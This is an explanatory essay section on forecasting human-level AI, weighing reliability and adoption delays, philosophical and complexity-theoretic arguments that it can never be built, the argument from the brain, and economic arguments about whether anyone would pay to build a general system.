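### Each extra nine of reliability

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. That is later than the AI companies expect but earlier than Erdil forecasts. Karpathy bases his argument on his experience with cars. A car that drives itself well 90% of the time makes an impressive demonstration, but getting to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does each further step to 99.9% and 99.99%.

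These steps matter because most jobs consist of long chains of actions. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it:

| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

When AI gets nine steps out of ten right, three more rounds of work of equal size remain, though someone who sees that success rate might think the work is nearly finished.

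People who expect AGI sooner can accept all this. On the same assumptions, each extra nine lets AI complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. That is a little over three doublings in task length, so at the pace Kokotajlo cited in 2025, a doubling about every six months, each nine would take about 20 months. Karpathy's equal steps and METR's exponential trend are therefore compatible. The timing of AGI depends on how many nines human work requires and whether they keep arriving at that pace. AI can also manage with fewer nines if it learns to notice and correct its own mistakes, as people do.

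How reliable an AI system needs to be also depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, says AI research assistants became useful before AI shopping agents did because a bad paragraph in a report is easy to delete, while a wrong purchase costs money. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 exchange with Cotra, Narayanan said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could solve the reliability problem without new ideas. But he would find it very convincing if a small team built a reliable shopping agent, even one too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

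### Slow use in the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change. They expect AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades. Their argument combines two delays, only one of which affects when human-level AI could exist.

The first delay is in learning. An AI that books travel will encounter cases its developers didn't anticipate, and Narayanan believes it will often have to learn to handle them while working for real organisations. The developers have to wait for those cases to come up, and customers may not want to suffer from the AI's mistakes. If most jobs are like this, AI can't become good at them much faster than it gets chances to practise on real work.

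Cotra replied that AI might learn general skills in cheaper settings, such as games, simulations or the AI companies themselves, and then need very little practice in each new job. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence against his view.

The second delay comes after AI can do the work. Hospitals, law firms and regulators are slow to change. Jobs also change as AI takes over parts of them. Narayanan expects people to move to the tasks AI can't yet do, so what a job such as running a company involves will keep changing. He also doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed ability a machine could have, because success means doing better than rivals, who could use the same AI.

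Narayanan thinks AI researchers overlook much of this when they predict the end of a profession. In a public discussion with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, he said they choose a test that captures a small part of a job, see scores rise quickly and assume the trend will continue. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Narayanan and Mitchell recall that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Narayanan says people in a profession usually know better than AI researchers what AI can't do in their field.

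Slow adoption greatly affects a forecast of economic growth but not a forecast of HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, since they tell respondents to ignore adoption. Someone could accept Kokotajlo's dates for what AI will be able to do and still agree with Narayanan that most workplaces will take decades to change.

Cotra mainly worries that slow adopters won't matter. AI may take decades to spread to every job, but AI companies could use it for their own research long before that, and outsiders might see little until the results arrived all at once. She asked Narayanan what he would think if outsiders could look inside those companies and saw AI systems working at the level of team leaders, handling purchases and moving large sums of money. He said it would substantially change his views. METR has since investigated Anthropic, which gave outsiders a partial look inside one of these companies,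 and found that people were still in charge.

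## The view that it can never be built

Erdil, Marcus and Narayanan doubt that human-level AI is close, but none of their arguments depends on its being impossible. A minority of researchers say that people will never build it. The main arguments for that view come from philosophy, logic, the study of complex systems and the theory of computation. Several of them apply only to particular approaches, such as one way of programming a computer or one way of training it.

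### Skills that nobody can write down

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers can't match skilled people, because skilled people mostly don't follow rules and computers can only follow rules. Forty years later, he refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire.

One of Dreyfus's examples of the first premise was choosing a present. People who grew up in a culture usually just know what would be suitable, but they couldn't write rules to cover every occasion. He also thought a chess master might have to work out what to do, while a grandmaster looks at the board and the right move comes to mind. AI researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to write everyday knowledge as logical rules, because each rule needed exceptions and the exceptions needed exceptions. In *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter from an early-2000s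 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig accept that Dreyfus was right about programs built on such rules.

The weak point is the second premise. A computer does follow instructions, but they don't have to be about presents or chess. In a neural network, they cover things like how to multiply numbers and how to adjust them after a mistake. The skill ends up in the numbers, which come from training. Nobody writes them or can easily read a rule off them. Russell and Norvig conclude that Dreyfus had found a problem with one way of programming computers rather than with computers in general.

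Dreyfus himself later moved towards this view. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people become experts in five stages, from following beginner's rules to responding instantly, and suggested that a neural network with a huge library of past cases might work in a similar way. But he never explained how a grandmaster becomes able to see the right move. If that ability comes from years of practice, a machine that learns from practice might acquire it too.

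### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving other statements from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system can do ordinary arithmetic and never contradicts itself, there is a true statement that it cannot prove.

Gödel constructed a statement, *G*, that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved *G*, it would contradict itself, so a consistent system can't prove *G*. That is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

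In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A computer is a formal system.
2. If it is consistent, there is therefore a true statement *G* that it can't prove.
3. A human being can see that *G* is true.
4. So no computer is equivalent to a human mind.

The mathematician Roger Penrose defended the argument in two books and added a version of his own. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which he defines "I am *F*" to mean that a system *F* contains every method of proof open to human beings. Suppose there is such a system. A mathematician who trusts those methods must believe that *F* is consistent, and can then conclude that *F*'s own statement *G* is true. But *F* can't prove *G*, so it doesn't contain every human method. Penrose suggested that human brains use quantum gravity to do what *F* can't.

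The main objection to Lucas's argument concerns his third premise. A mathematician can prove that *G* is true *if* the system is consistent, but the system can normally prove that too. She can conclude that *G* is true, which the system cannot prove, only if she also knows that the system is consistent. She may have good reason to believe this about a short list of axioms, but a system equivalent to all of her own reasoning would be enormous, and she would have no way to check it. She could be equivalent to *F* without knowing that *F* is consistent, or even which system *F* is.

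People have also been wrong about what they thought they could see was true. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it helped get him elected to the Royal Society. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. A correct proof didn't appear until 1977, and it relied on a computer.

Russell and Norvig add that everyone has blind spots of the kind Gödel found. Their example is the sentence "J. R. Lucas cannot consistently assert that this sentence is true." Other people can see that it is true, and so could a machine, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, and nobody thinks less of him for that. They also note that Gödel's theorem covers idealised computers with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. But brains are finite too, so this doesn't help either side much.

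Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their conclusion would have little to do with human-level AI as the surveys define it, which is the ability to do people's jobs. Those jobs don't require anyone to prove their own Gödel statement. And if brains do depend on unusual physics, engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same physics.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith don't think that the mind has a non-physical part, but they still think AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend an argument they first made at book length in 2022:

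1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a living body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partly and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

They use "complex system" to mean one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. Its behaviour is also non-ergodic, meaning that averages over many cases can be a poor guide to how one case develops over time. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, because engineers can write equations for it.

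They illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average amount of money across all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player who starts with $100 has about 52 cents after 100 rounds. The average is over $13,000 because a few extremely lucky players become very rich.

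Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar problem. Training reduces a model's average error on a sample of past cases. The usual mathematical guarantee that the model will do well on new cases holds only if they come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as before. Human life keeps producing new situations, they argue, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

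That much is right, but a machine can succeed without a guarantee. A doctor who trained in 2010 has no mathematical guarantee that her training will help with a disease discovered in 2030, yet it probably will. To prove that human-level AI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that nothing a machine learns from the past can carry over well enough to new situations.

Their own account of people makes this argument harder to defend. They define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they say the brain can do this. But the brain does it without a complete mathematical model of the world, so a machine might be able to as well.

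Landgrebe and Smith could answer that engineers would then need a model of the brain, which is itself a complex system. But engineers have already built machines that do things nobody knows how to model explicitly. For example, nobody wrote equations for English before training the first chatbots. Landgrebe and Smith call language models partial models that capture things like mostly correct syntax, and they don't think further training can make these models complete. They also argue that people use practical skills unconsciously, so no one could ever collect the data to teach those skills to a machine. This argument is close to Dreyfus's first premise. It doesn't account for learning by trial and error, which requires a way to tell success from failure but no record of how people do the task.

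They are more convincing about the universal approximation theorem, which some of their opponents rely on. The theorem shows that a large enough neural network can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. But it doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that human behaviour is a fixed function of this kind, so it can't prove that human-level AI is achievable.

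*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that nobody can call a system generally intelligent without specifying the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. A small change in the mix of tasks can change whether the system qualifies. The paper states explicitly that it isn't arguing against progress in AI, and its reasoning applies to an unqualified "never" as much as to an unqualified "soon". HLMI mostly avoids the problem because its definition covers every task and sets a limit on cost.

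### The proof about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that some program could behave like a person. They claim to have proved that learning from data could not produce such a program in a realistic amount of time.

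They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, no larger than some limit *K*, that responds to situations in a human-like way.

The standard for "human-like" is extremely low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them would be human-like in a given situation. A program that chose at random would be right 1% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's only has to do slightly better. In symbols, if *B* is the set of possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the human-like ones in situation *s*, her program *A* must satisfy:

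Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation, and *ε*(*n*) is the margin over chance. The margin can shrink as situations get more complicated, but not too quickly. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

The question is whether any method can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, at a billion steps a second, a method that takes *n*³ steps would finish in a thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no polynomial-time method can solve it.

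The proof links Dr Ingenia's problem to one called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone can draw examples that each consist of a string of *n* bits and a label, 0 or 1. She knows that either a fast program of at most a certain size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. She has to work out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

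Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her own problem. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours:

1. Run Dr Ingenia's method on the examples several times, to get several programs.
2. Test each program on new examples.
3. If the best one clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, there isn't one.

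That would be a fast solution to a problem that doesn't have one, so Dr Ingenia can't have a fast method. This conclusion depends on a large family of hard problems having no fast solution, which almost all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

What van Rooij and colleagues have proved is therefore a claim about all-purpose learning. No fast method can take examples from *any* source that a small program could imitate, and find a program that beats chance. To get from there to "people will never build human-level AI", someone would need to add that:

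- human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn from;
- it is too hard at the level of complexity that human work actually involves;
- engineers have no other way to build a machine that can do the work.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, criticises the proof for assuming the first of these. Van Rooij and colleagues use the same letter for the source of human behaviour and for the arbitrary source in the proof, and nothing in the mathematics is specific to people. If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also show that computers can't learn to tell light pictures from dark ones, or to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, even though a neural network learned to recognise them in 2012.

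Human behaviour has a lot of structure that an arbitrary source doesn't. Chess players make legal moves, for instance, and writers mostly use grammatical sentences. A learning method can take advantage of such structure, just as the networks used for ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr Ingenia works under ideal conditions, so the real problem is at least as hard as hers. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works for any source.

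Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing to human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, if a person encrypts messages with a secret random key, nobody could learn to predict the result from examples. Guerzhoy calls this an unnatural problem. A machine could also do that person's job without predicting her messages, by encrypting them with its own key. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, only that nobody has proved it isn't.

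The second addition is a problem because the theorem describes how quickly a problem gets harder as it grows, not how hard it is at any particular size. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of stops is also intractable in general, yet mathematicians have found the exact answer for a case with 85,900 stops.

The third is the easiest to doubt. Dr Ingenia can use any method, but she has only examples of human behaviour to work from. Real engineers can also let a machine try things and learn from the results, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. HLMI has to do people's work, but it can use methods that no person would.

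Van Rooij and colleagues use their conclusion mainly to dispute the claim that AGI is inevitable and will arrive within a few decades. They are right that nobody has proved it inevitable. But someone can give human-level AI a 90% chance by 2040 without thinking it is inevitable.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols in the book and follows its instructions to send back perfect answers. The people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

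Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't rule out human-level AI, though people often count it among the arguments that do. It assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so if the room translated contracts, its customers would get good translations. Philosophers distinguish between "weak AI", the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and "strong AI", the claim that such machines would really be thinking. Searle argued against strong AI, but a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires only weak AI.

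Searle also compared a computer simulation of a mind to a simulation of a storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. Russell and Norvig reply that a simulation of addition *is* addition, and that it isn't obvious whether thinking is more like addition or a storm. Forecasters don't have to settle this, because a machine can prepare a correct tax return whether or not it understands anything. A person could therefore agree with everything Searle said and still give 2030 as their median year.

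Understanding might matter in a few jobs, if people want a priest or therapist who really feels something, but Grace and colleagues' question excludes such tasks.

### What the arguments predicted

In 1950 Alan Turing listed things that people said a machine could never do, including learning from experience, using words properly and enjoying strawberries and cream. Machines now routinely learn from experience, and chatbots generally use words properly. Nobody has worked out how to check whether a machine enjoys food, but a machine could do most jobs without that ability.

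The Dreyfus brothers made more specific claims in 1986, when they listed problems with neural networks. Most of these have since become much less serious:

| Problem the Dreyfus brothers saw | What happened |
|---|---|
| Networks need background knowledge, and nobody knows how to give it to them | Language models pick up a great deal of it from text |
| A human trainer has to supply the right answers | Networks also learn by predicting missing data and by trial and error |
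| If the features a network looks for prove inadequate, there is no known way to add new ones | Networks now learn features for themselves |
| Nobody understands how brains direct the senses to what is relevant well enough to guide AI research | By the early 2000s, some robots used a mathematical theory of which information is worth seeking |

Russell and Norvig regarded progress on problems like these as evidence that AI was advancing, not that it was impossible. Such lists can quickly become outdated. Their own chapter, for example, included open-ended conversation among the things computers were still bad at.

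Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 argument that AI models couldn't emulate dialogue has also held up poorly. They reasoned that speakers keep creating new contexts and changing what they intend, but chatbots now hold long conversations on subjects that nobody prepared them for. To argue that this still isn't dialogue in the full sense, Landgrebe and Smith would need to describe a conversation that only a person can have.

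They now predict that tests that use new material, kept out of training and constantly replaced, will show that machines can't handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, because most long sentences that people type into a chatbot have never appeared anywhere before, and it usually handles them. A weaker version, that machines fail when the material is different enough, can't be tested until someone specifies how different it must be.

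Landgrebe and Smith's evidence from software tests is mixed. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, after finding that models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory, which would make scores too high. But OpenAI also found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model often got wrong, including tests that rejected correct solutions and so would have lowered scores. On a later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models couldn't have seen, leading models scored about 23% when it came out, compared with over 70% on the older one. Some of the drop was due to harder tasks, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, and a machine that couldn't cope with anything new should have scored about zero.

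To their credit, they say that flawed benchmarks don't show that AGI is impossible, and they have made a prediction that others can at least try to test.

It is harder to say what would count against van Rooij and colleagues. They say that current AI fails to meet even Dr Ingenia's low standard, yet a chatbot's replies to everyday questions are appropriate far more often than random text would be. They could answer that everyday questions are too simple and the failure will appear in more complicated situations. But the theorem includes no threshold for how complicated, so no success would ever refute that answer. They do predict that careful tests will find differences between AI and people, and such tests often do, but a machine can do a person's job despite large differences.

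The only thing Lucas and Penrose said a machine couldn't do was establish the truth of its own Gödel statement, so they predicted nothing about ordinary work. Searle assumed from the start that the machine could behave perfectly, so nothing it does could prove him wrong.

### The argument from the brain

The usual reason for thinking human-level AI is possible is that the human brain, a physical object, already does everything human workers do. If people can copy the brain, or match its abilities with something else, they can build human-level AI.

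The philosopher David Chalmers set out a careful version of this in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity*:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it, meaning that they can build a system that copies its workings closely enough to behave in the same way.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something prevents it.

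A disaster could prevent human-level AI, for example, or people could decide not to build it. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, so even if the argument works, it doesn't support a forecast of 2030 over one of 2200.

The first premise is less controversial than it may sound. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and van Rooij and colleagues are willing to treat thinking as computation. Penrose thinks the brain is physical but doubts that a computer could imitate its physics. Someone who rejects the premise completely must believe that the mind has a non-physical part and that people can't do their work without it.

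Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Landgrebe and Smith discuss a version that relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. They object that this principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that even if it is true, a simulation would need the right equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the brain's surroundings, which is more than anyone could measure.

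But an emulation probably doesn't need to reproduce every particle. The molecules in a living brain are constantly moving and being replaced, yet the person can still think. People can usually think normally after a cup of coffee too, even though it slightly changes the brain's chemistry. Landgrebe and Smith point out that some small changes do matter, since psychoactive drugs can seriously disrupt how a brain works. Nobody yet knows which details an emulation could leave out, so nobody knows how hard it would be to make one.

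They also say that a perfect simulation of one brain would follow only one path through an unpredictable world and couldn't predict that world. The same is true of every human worker, so human-level AI only has to cope with surprises about as well as people do, not foresee them.

Chalmers's third premise is fairly safe if "human-level" refers to what the system can do. Searle would deny that a computer emulation understood anything, but he could accept that it might work. Cost is a bigger problem for forecasts, since an emulation that used as much electricity as a small town would be too expensive to count as HLMI.

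People may be able to build human-level AI without copying the brain, just as they built aeroplanes without copying birds. Chalmers also argued from evolution, which produced human intelligence without understanding anything. That suggests engineers could produce it without fully understanding it either. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years across a whole planet, so its success doesn't show that engineers have the time and resources for a similar search.

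Something can be possible in principle but not achievable in practice. Russell and Norvig note that a computer with *k* bits of storage can hold 2ᵏ different programs, so in theory anyone could find the best one by testing them all. With only 1,000 bits, about enough for a text message, there are far more programs than atoms in the observable universe. The best program certainly exists, but nobody could find it by testing them all. Van Rooij and colleagues make the same point by quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who said that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

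The argument from the brain is a strong reply to people who think no machine could ever do what people do, but a much weaker one to people who think humans will never manage to build such a machine. Whether they succeed depends on how much brain research, computing power and luck the job would take, and the progress of AI systems is better evidence about that than any argument from first principles.

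Chalmers and the philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed the same gap in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, at a public event in New York in 2019. Chalmers took the side of "possible". Dennett agreed that conscious AI was possible in principle and needed no secret ingredients, but he didn't expect anyone to see it, partly because he doubted it would be worth making.

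## The claim that no one would pay for it

Daniel Dennett believed that engineers could, in principle, build a robotic bird that weighed three or four ounces, flew around a room, caught flies and landed on a twig, but he didn't think anyone should. In a 2009 interview with Big Think, he guessed that the bird would cost far more than sending people to the moon. He said that there were already plenty of birds, and that engineers could learn what they needed by studying flight and navigation separately.

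In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) also doubted that anyone would make a conscious robot. He gave "mundane, economic reasons, not theoretical reasons", mainly that such robots would probably always cost too much. In a 2019 debate with Chalmers about superintelligence, he compared many imagined AI projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which people could build but which he didn't expect them to build even in a thousand years.

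Human-level AI doesn't have to be conscious, though, and Dennett accepted that machines could be very intelligent without being conscious in any interesting way. He wanted people to build "smart tools" instead of "artificial colleagues". A set of tools that could do every job would still be human-level AI, so his argument about conscious robots doesn't apply to it directly. But his question about conscious robots, "who would pay for it?", is a fair one to ask about human-level AI too.

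A human body has trillions of parts, and Dennett estimated that if a conscious robot needed all that complexity, making one would take more than the world's entire scientific and engineering resources for millennia. But he called this argument "dubious on its face", because engineers can often replace a complicated part with a simple one. Artificial heart valves, for example, work very well and are far simpler than real ones. The version published with the Royal Society, *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* (Dennett, 1994), also gives cost as an example of a "trivial" reason for doubt, as opposed to a "deep" one. It is trivial because it would teach us nothing about minds. A forecaster should take it as seriously as a deep reason, because either could prevent the machine from being built.

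The price of human-level AI also depends on how engineers build it. Dennett worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to learn from experience, a little like a baby. He thought this might be much easier than building an adult mind by hand, and the team could copy whatever Cog learned into the next version. In 2019 he still thought that designing an artificial agent by hand would be harder than people expected. He objected to letting one learn and evolve because people wouldn't control the result, but he didn't say it would cost too much.

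### Paying to build it and paying to use it

Applied to human-level AI, the cost argument looks like this:

1. Building human-level AI would cost a vast amount of money.
2. Human workers and narrow systems, meaning software built for one task or a few similar ones, can give buyers what they want for less.
3. Companies, investors and governments pay for something only if they expect enough in return.
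4. So no one will pay for human-level AI, and it will never exist.

"Pay for it" could mean paying to use the machine or paying to build it. An employer deciding whether to use it compares its running cost with a wage. HLMI is by definition cheaper than human workers, so if it exists, everyone who now pays wages has a reason to buy it.

Paying to build human-level AI is riskier than paying to use it, because funders have to spend the money before anyone knows whether the machine will work, how long it will take to build or whether a competitor will copy it. The claim that no one would pay is therefore much stronger when it is about development, since funders might never back even a machine that would be very profitable to use.

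Even then, "never" might be the wrong answer to Grace and colleagues' question about occupations, which concerns only feasibility. The date experts are asked to estimate would already have passed if engineers knew how to build the machines but nobody would fund the factory, though not if nobody had funded the research.

Chalmers's argument from the brain allowed for such obstacles, which he called "defeaters". Some are situational, such as a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, because either people don't want to build it or they actively stop each other. Cost is a situational defeater if a robot would use up the world's resources for millennia, and a motivational one if the robot, like Dennett's bird, would merely be a bad use of money.

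Chalmers thought that motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, although he didn't find it obvious that there would be any. He once asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its dangers. They mostly thought it wouldn't, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power would develop the technology first.

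### Why people and narrow systems might be enough

Employers already pay people a great deal for work that human-level AI could do. Erdil estimated that work people can do remotely comes to about $20 trillion a year. The argument that no one would pay for such AI is that the world already has about eight billion people who can do the work. Dennett made this point about conscious agents in 2019, when he said that "we've got plenty of them around and they're quite wonderful". But a person who wants a bird in the garden doesn't have to pay it, whereas employers do have to pay workers, who would be much cheaper if they were as plentiful as the argument suggests.

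A forum post, *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, gives several other reasons. Most companies that use machine learning use simple models, because a competent data scientist won't choose a complicated model when a simple one will do. Making a model larger also brings smaller and smaller improvements. These points explain why most companies wouldn't build AGI, but it would take only one company to build it. The post also mentions that small improvements might be worth a lot of money, because the best search engine can be 100 times more profitable than the second best.

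Testing is a more serious problem. Before a company releases a program that reads X-rays, it can test the program on X-rays. A system that is supposed to do any task has no obvious list of tests. If its developers make it better at law, they also have to check that they haven't made it worse at medicine.

Employers have a similar problem with people and mostly solve it by testing them only for the job, as when a hospital assesses a surgeon only on surgery. A company that sells a general system could test it for the uses it sells and leave other uses to other sellers. That would still be a lot of testing, but customers would pay for it one type of use at a time.

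The post's last reason is that the money could do more good elsewhere. People may be better at planning, for instance, while machines are better at looking through millions of images, so a sensible company might hire people and buy machines that help them. This is good advice for most companies, but it is less convincing as a forecast of what a few very rich ones will do, particularly if machines become better at planning too.

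*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) makes the most thorough case for specialised systems. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, points out that buyers want particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single service needs every ability. Buyers also need a general way to get new services, which AI can provide by helping to develop them. In his model, engineers build many specialised systems out of shared parts. They can test a part for vision or planning separately, reuse it elsewhere and have competing systems check each other's work.

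Drexler contrasts this with AGI, by which he means a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. He thinks such an agent would be harder to build and more dangerous, and wouldn't provide any service that the specialised systems couldn't. He therefore sees little practical reason to make one.

That is an argument about what form AI will take, not an argument against human-level AI as the surveys define it. Drexler calls his model "comprehensive AI services" and says that "comprehensive" means effectively the same as the "general" in AGI. If separate machines could together do every task better and more cheaply than people, HLMI would have arrived, even if no single machine could both cook dinner and audit a bank. Drexler also thinks people will probably build AGI in his sense unless someone stops them, because so many people want it.

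He may also have overlooked investors. In 2019 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, how the company planned to make money. According to Merchant's report for the AI Now Institute, Altman said he had no idea, and that OpenAI had told its investors it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Altman said he meant it. Investors like these want money from whichever service turns out to be profitable, whether or not it is translation. A general system is useful to them because nobody has to know in advance which service that will be.

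### When one general system is cheaper

Whether a general system is worth building depends partly on how many jobs it can do. Suppose that buyers want machines for *N* different tasks. A narrow system for each one costs *c* to develop, so the total is *Nc*. A general system costs *C* to develop, and then *a* to adapt to each task, for instance by connecting it to a customer's records and testing it. That comes to *C* + *Na*. The general system is cheaper if:

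*C* < *N*(*c* − *a*)

In other words, its development has to cost less than it saves on all the tasks together. With invented figures of $100 billion to develop the general system and $50 million for each narrow one, the number of tasks it needs is:

| Cost of adapting the general system to a task | Saving per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $49 million | About 2,000 |
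| $5 million | $45 million | About 2,200 |
| $25 million | $25 million | 4,000 |
| $45 million | $5 million | 20,000 |
| $50 million | Nothing | It never breaks even |

Dennett's bird has a very small *N*. It catches flies and sits on twigs, and hardly anyone would pay for either. Human work includes many thousands of tasks, so a large development cost matters much less if adapting the system to each one is cheap. Someone who thinks no one will pay for a general system should therefore argue that *a* is high, because every new job would need a lot of special engineering. Larsen's remark that current systems often need such work in a new field is evidence for this. If a machine could learn a job roughly as a new employee does, *a* would be low.

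The formula leaves out running costs, which often favour narrow systems. Suppose adapting the general system saves $45 million on a task, but each use costs one cent more than with a narrow system. After 4.5 billion uses, the extra cost cancels out the saving. A company that filters billions of emails should probably keep its narrow filter, while a general system makes more sense for a job that comes up 10,000 times a year. So the two can coexist, and the continued success of narrow systems wouldn't show that nobody wants a general one.

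The formula also leaves out work that no one would automate with a narrow system. If automating a task would save $20 million in wages over the life of the software, nobody will spend $50 million on a program for it, so people keep doing the task. A general system that costs $5 million to adapt could take over that task at a profit. The general system's market is therefore larger than all the existing markets for narrow systems combined.

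Drexler would probably object that *c* isn't fixed. Engineers who have good parts for vision, language and planning can build each new service more cheaply than the last. If *c* falls far enough, a separate general system isn't worth building. But someone has to pay for the shared parts, and a collection of parts that makes every new service cheap already provides most of what *C* was supposed to pay for.

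### Copies, competitors and half a bridge

Each person has to learn a job individually, but a company can train a model once and copy it. A $100 billion development cost spread over 100 million copies comes to $1,000 each, not counting the chips and electricity to run them. Copies can also share what they learn. Drexler gives the example of a thousand self-driving cars, which collect experience a thousand times as fast as one and whose owners can split the cost of the training. Dennett had noticed the same advantage when he described copying Cog's skills into its successor.

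An AI system may also work faster than a person and at any hour. These advantages weaken the argument that no one would pay for AI because people can already do the work. A company that needs 10,000 extra accountants for the last week of March can't easily hire them, but it could rent 10,000 copies of a program if there were enough chips to run them.

Competition gives companies another reason to pay. Imagine two companies that share a market worth $400 billion in profit. Either can spend $100 billion on a general system. If only one does, it takes the whole market, and if both do, they still split it equally. One company's profit is then:

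| | Its rival builds one | Its rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It builds one | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| It doesn't | Nothing | $200 billion |

Each company earns more by building, whatever the other does. But if both build, each earns $100 billion less than if neither had. In a market like this, the spending makes sense for each company even though it makes the industry poorer.

Google may be in a situation like this. It added AI answers to its search engine to keep up with chatbots, and The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that the answers' popularity has made search less profitable. If Google had not added them, it might have lost users as well.

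In his debate with Dennett, Chalmers expected the same pressures to push people towards autonomous AI. Dennett hoped that AI would give advice and people would decide what to do with it, as a driver does with a map. Chalmers replied that Tesla had already gone further, with a button that let the car follow the route itself on motorways. He expected armies and financial firms to do the same, because waiting for a person would make them slower than their rivals. Dennett didn't deny these pressures, but he said that if they led inevitably to autonomous AI, people were in for a very bad future. He also expected a large market for artificial companions for old people, and he disliked that prospect too.

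The comparison with an Atlantic bridge fails for a different reason, which is that AI can be very useful before it reaches human level. A company can sell a model that writes code, spend the money on a better one and sell that too. Half a bridge would be useless, so somebody would have to agree to pay for all of it up front.

Nobody has to approve the full price of human-level AI if it can be developed in profitable steps. Suppose it would cost $5 trillion in total, split into ten steps of $500 billion. If each step produces something that customers will buy for more than the step cost, the project pays for itself throughout. It stops paying for itself if one step is much harder than the others and produces nothing to sell. Investors would then have to fund that step expecting the next one to be profitable.

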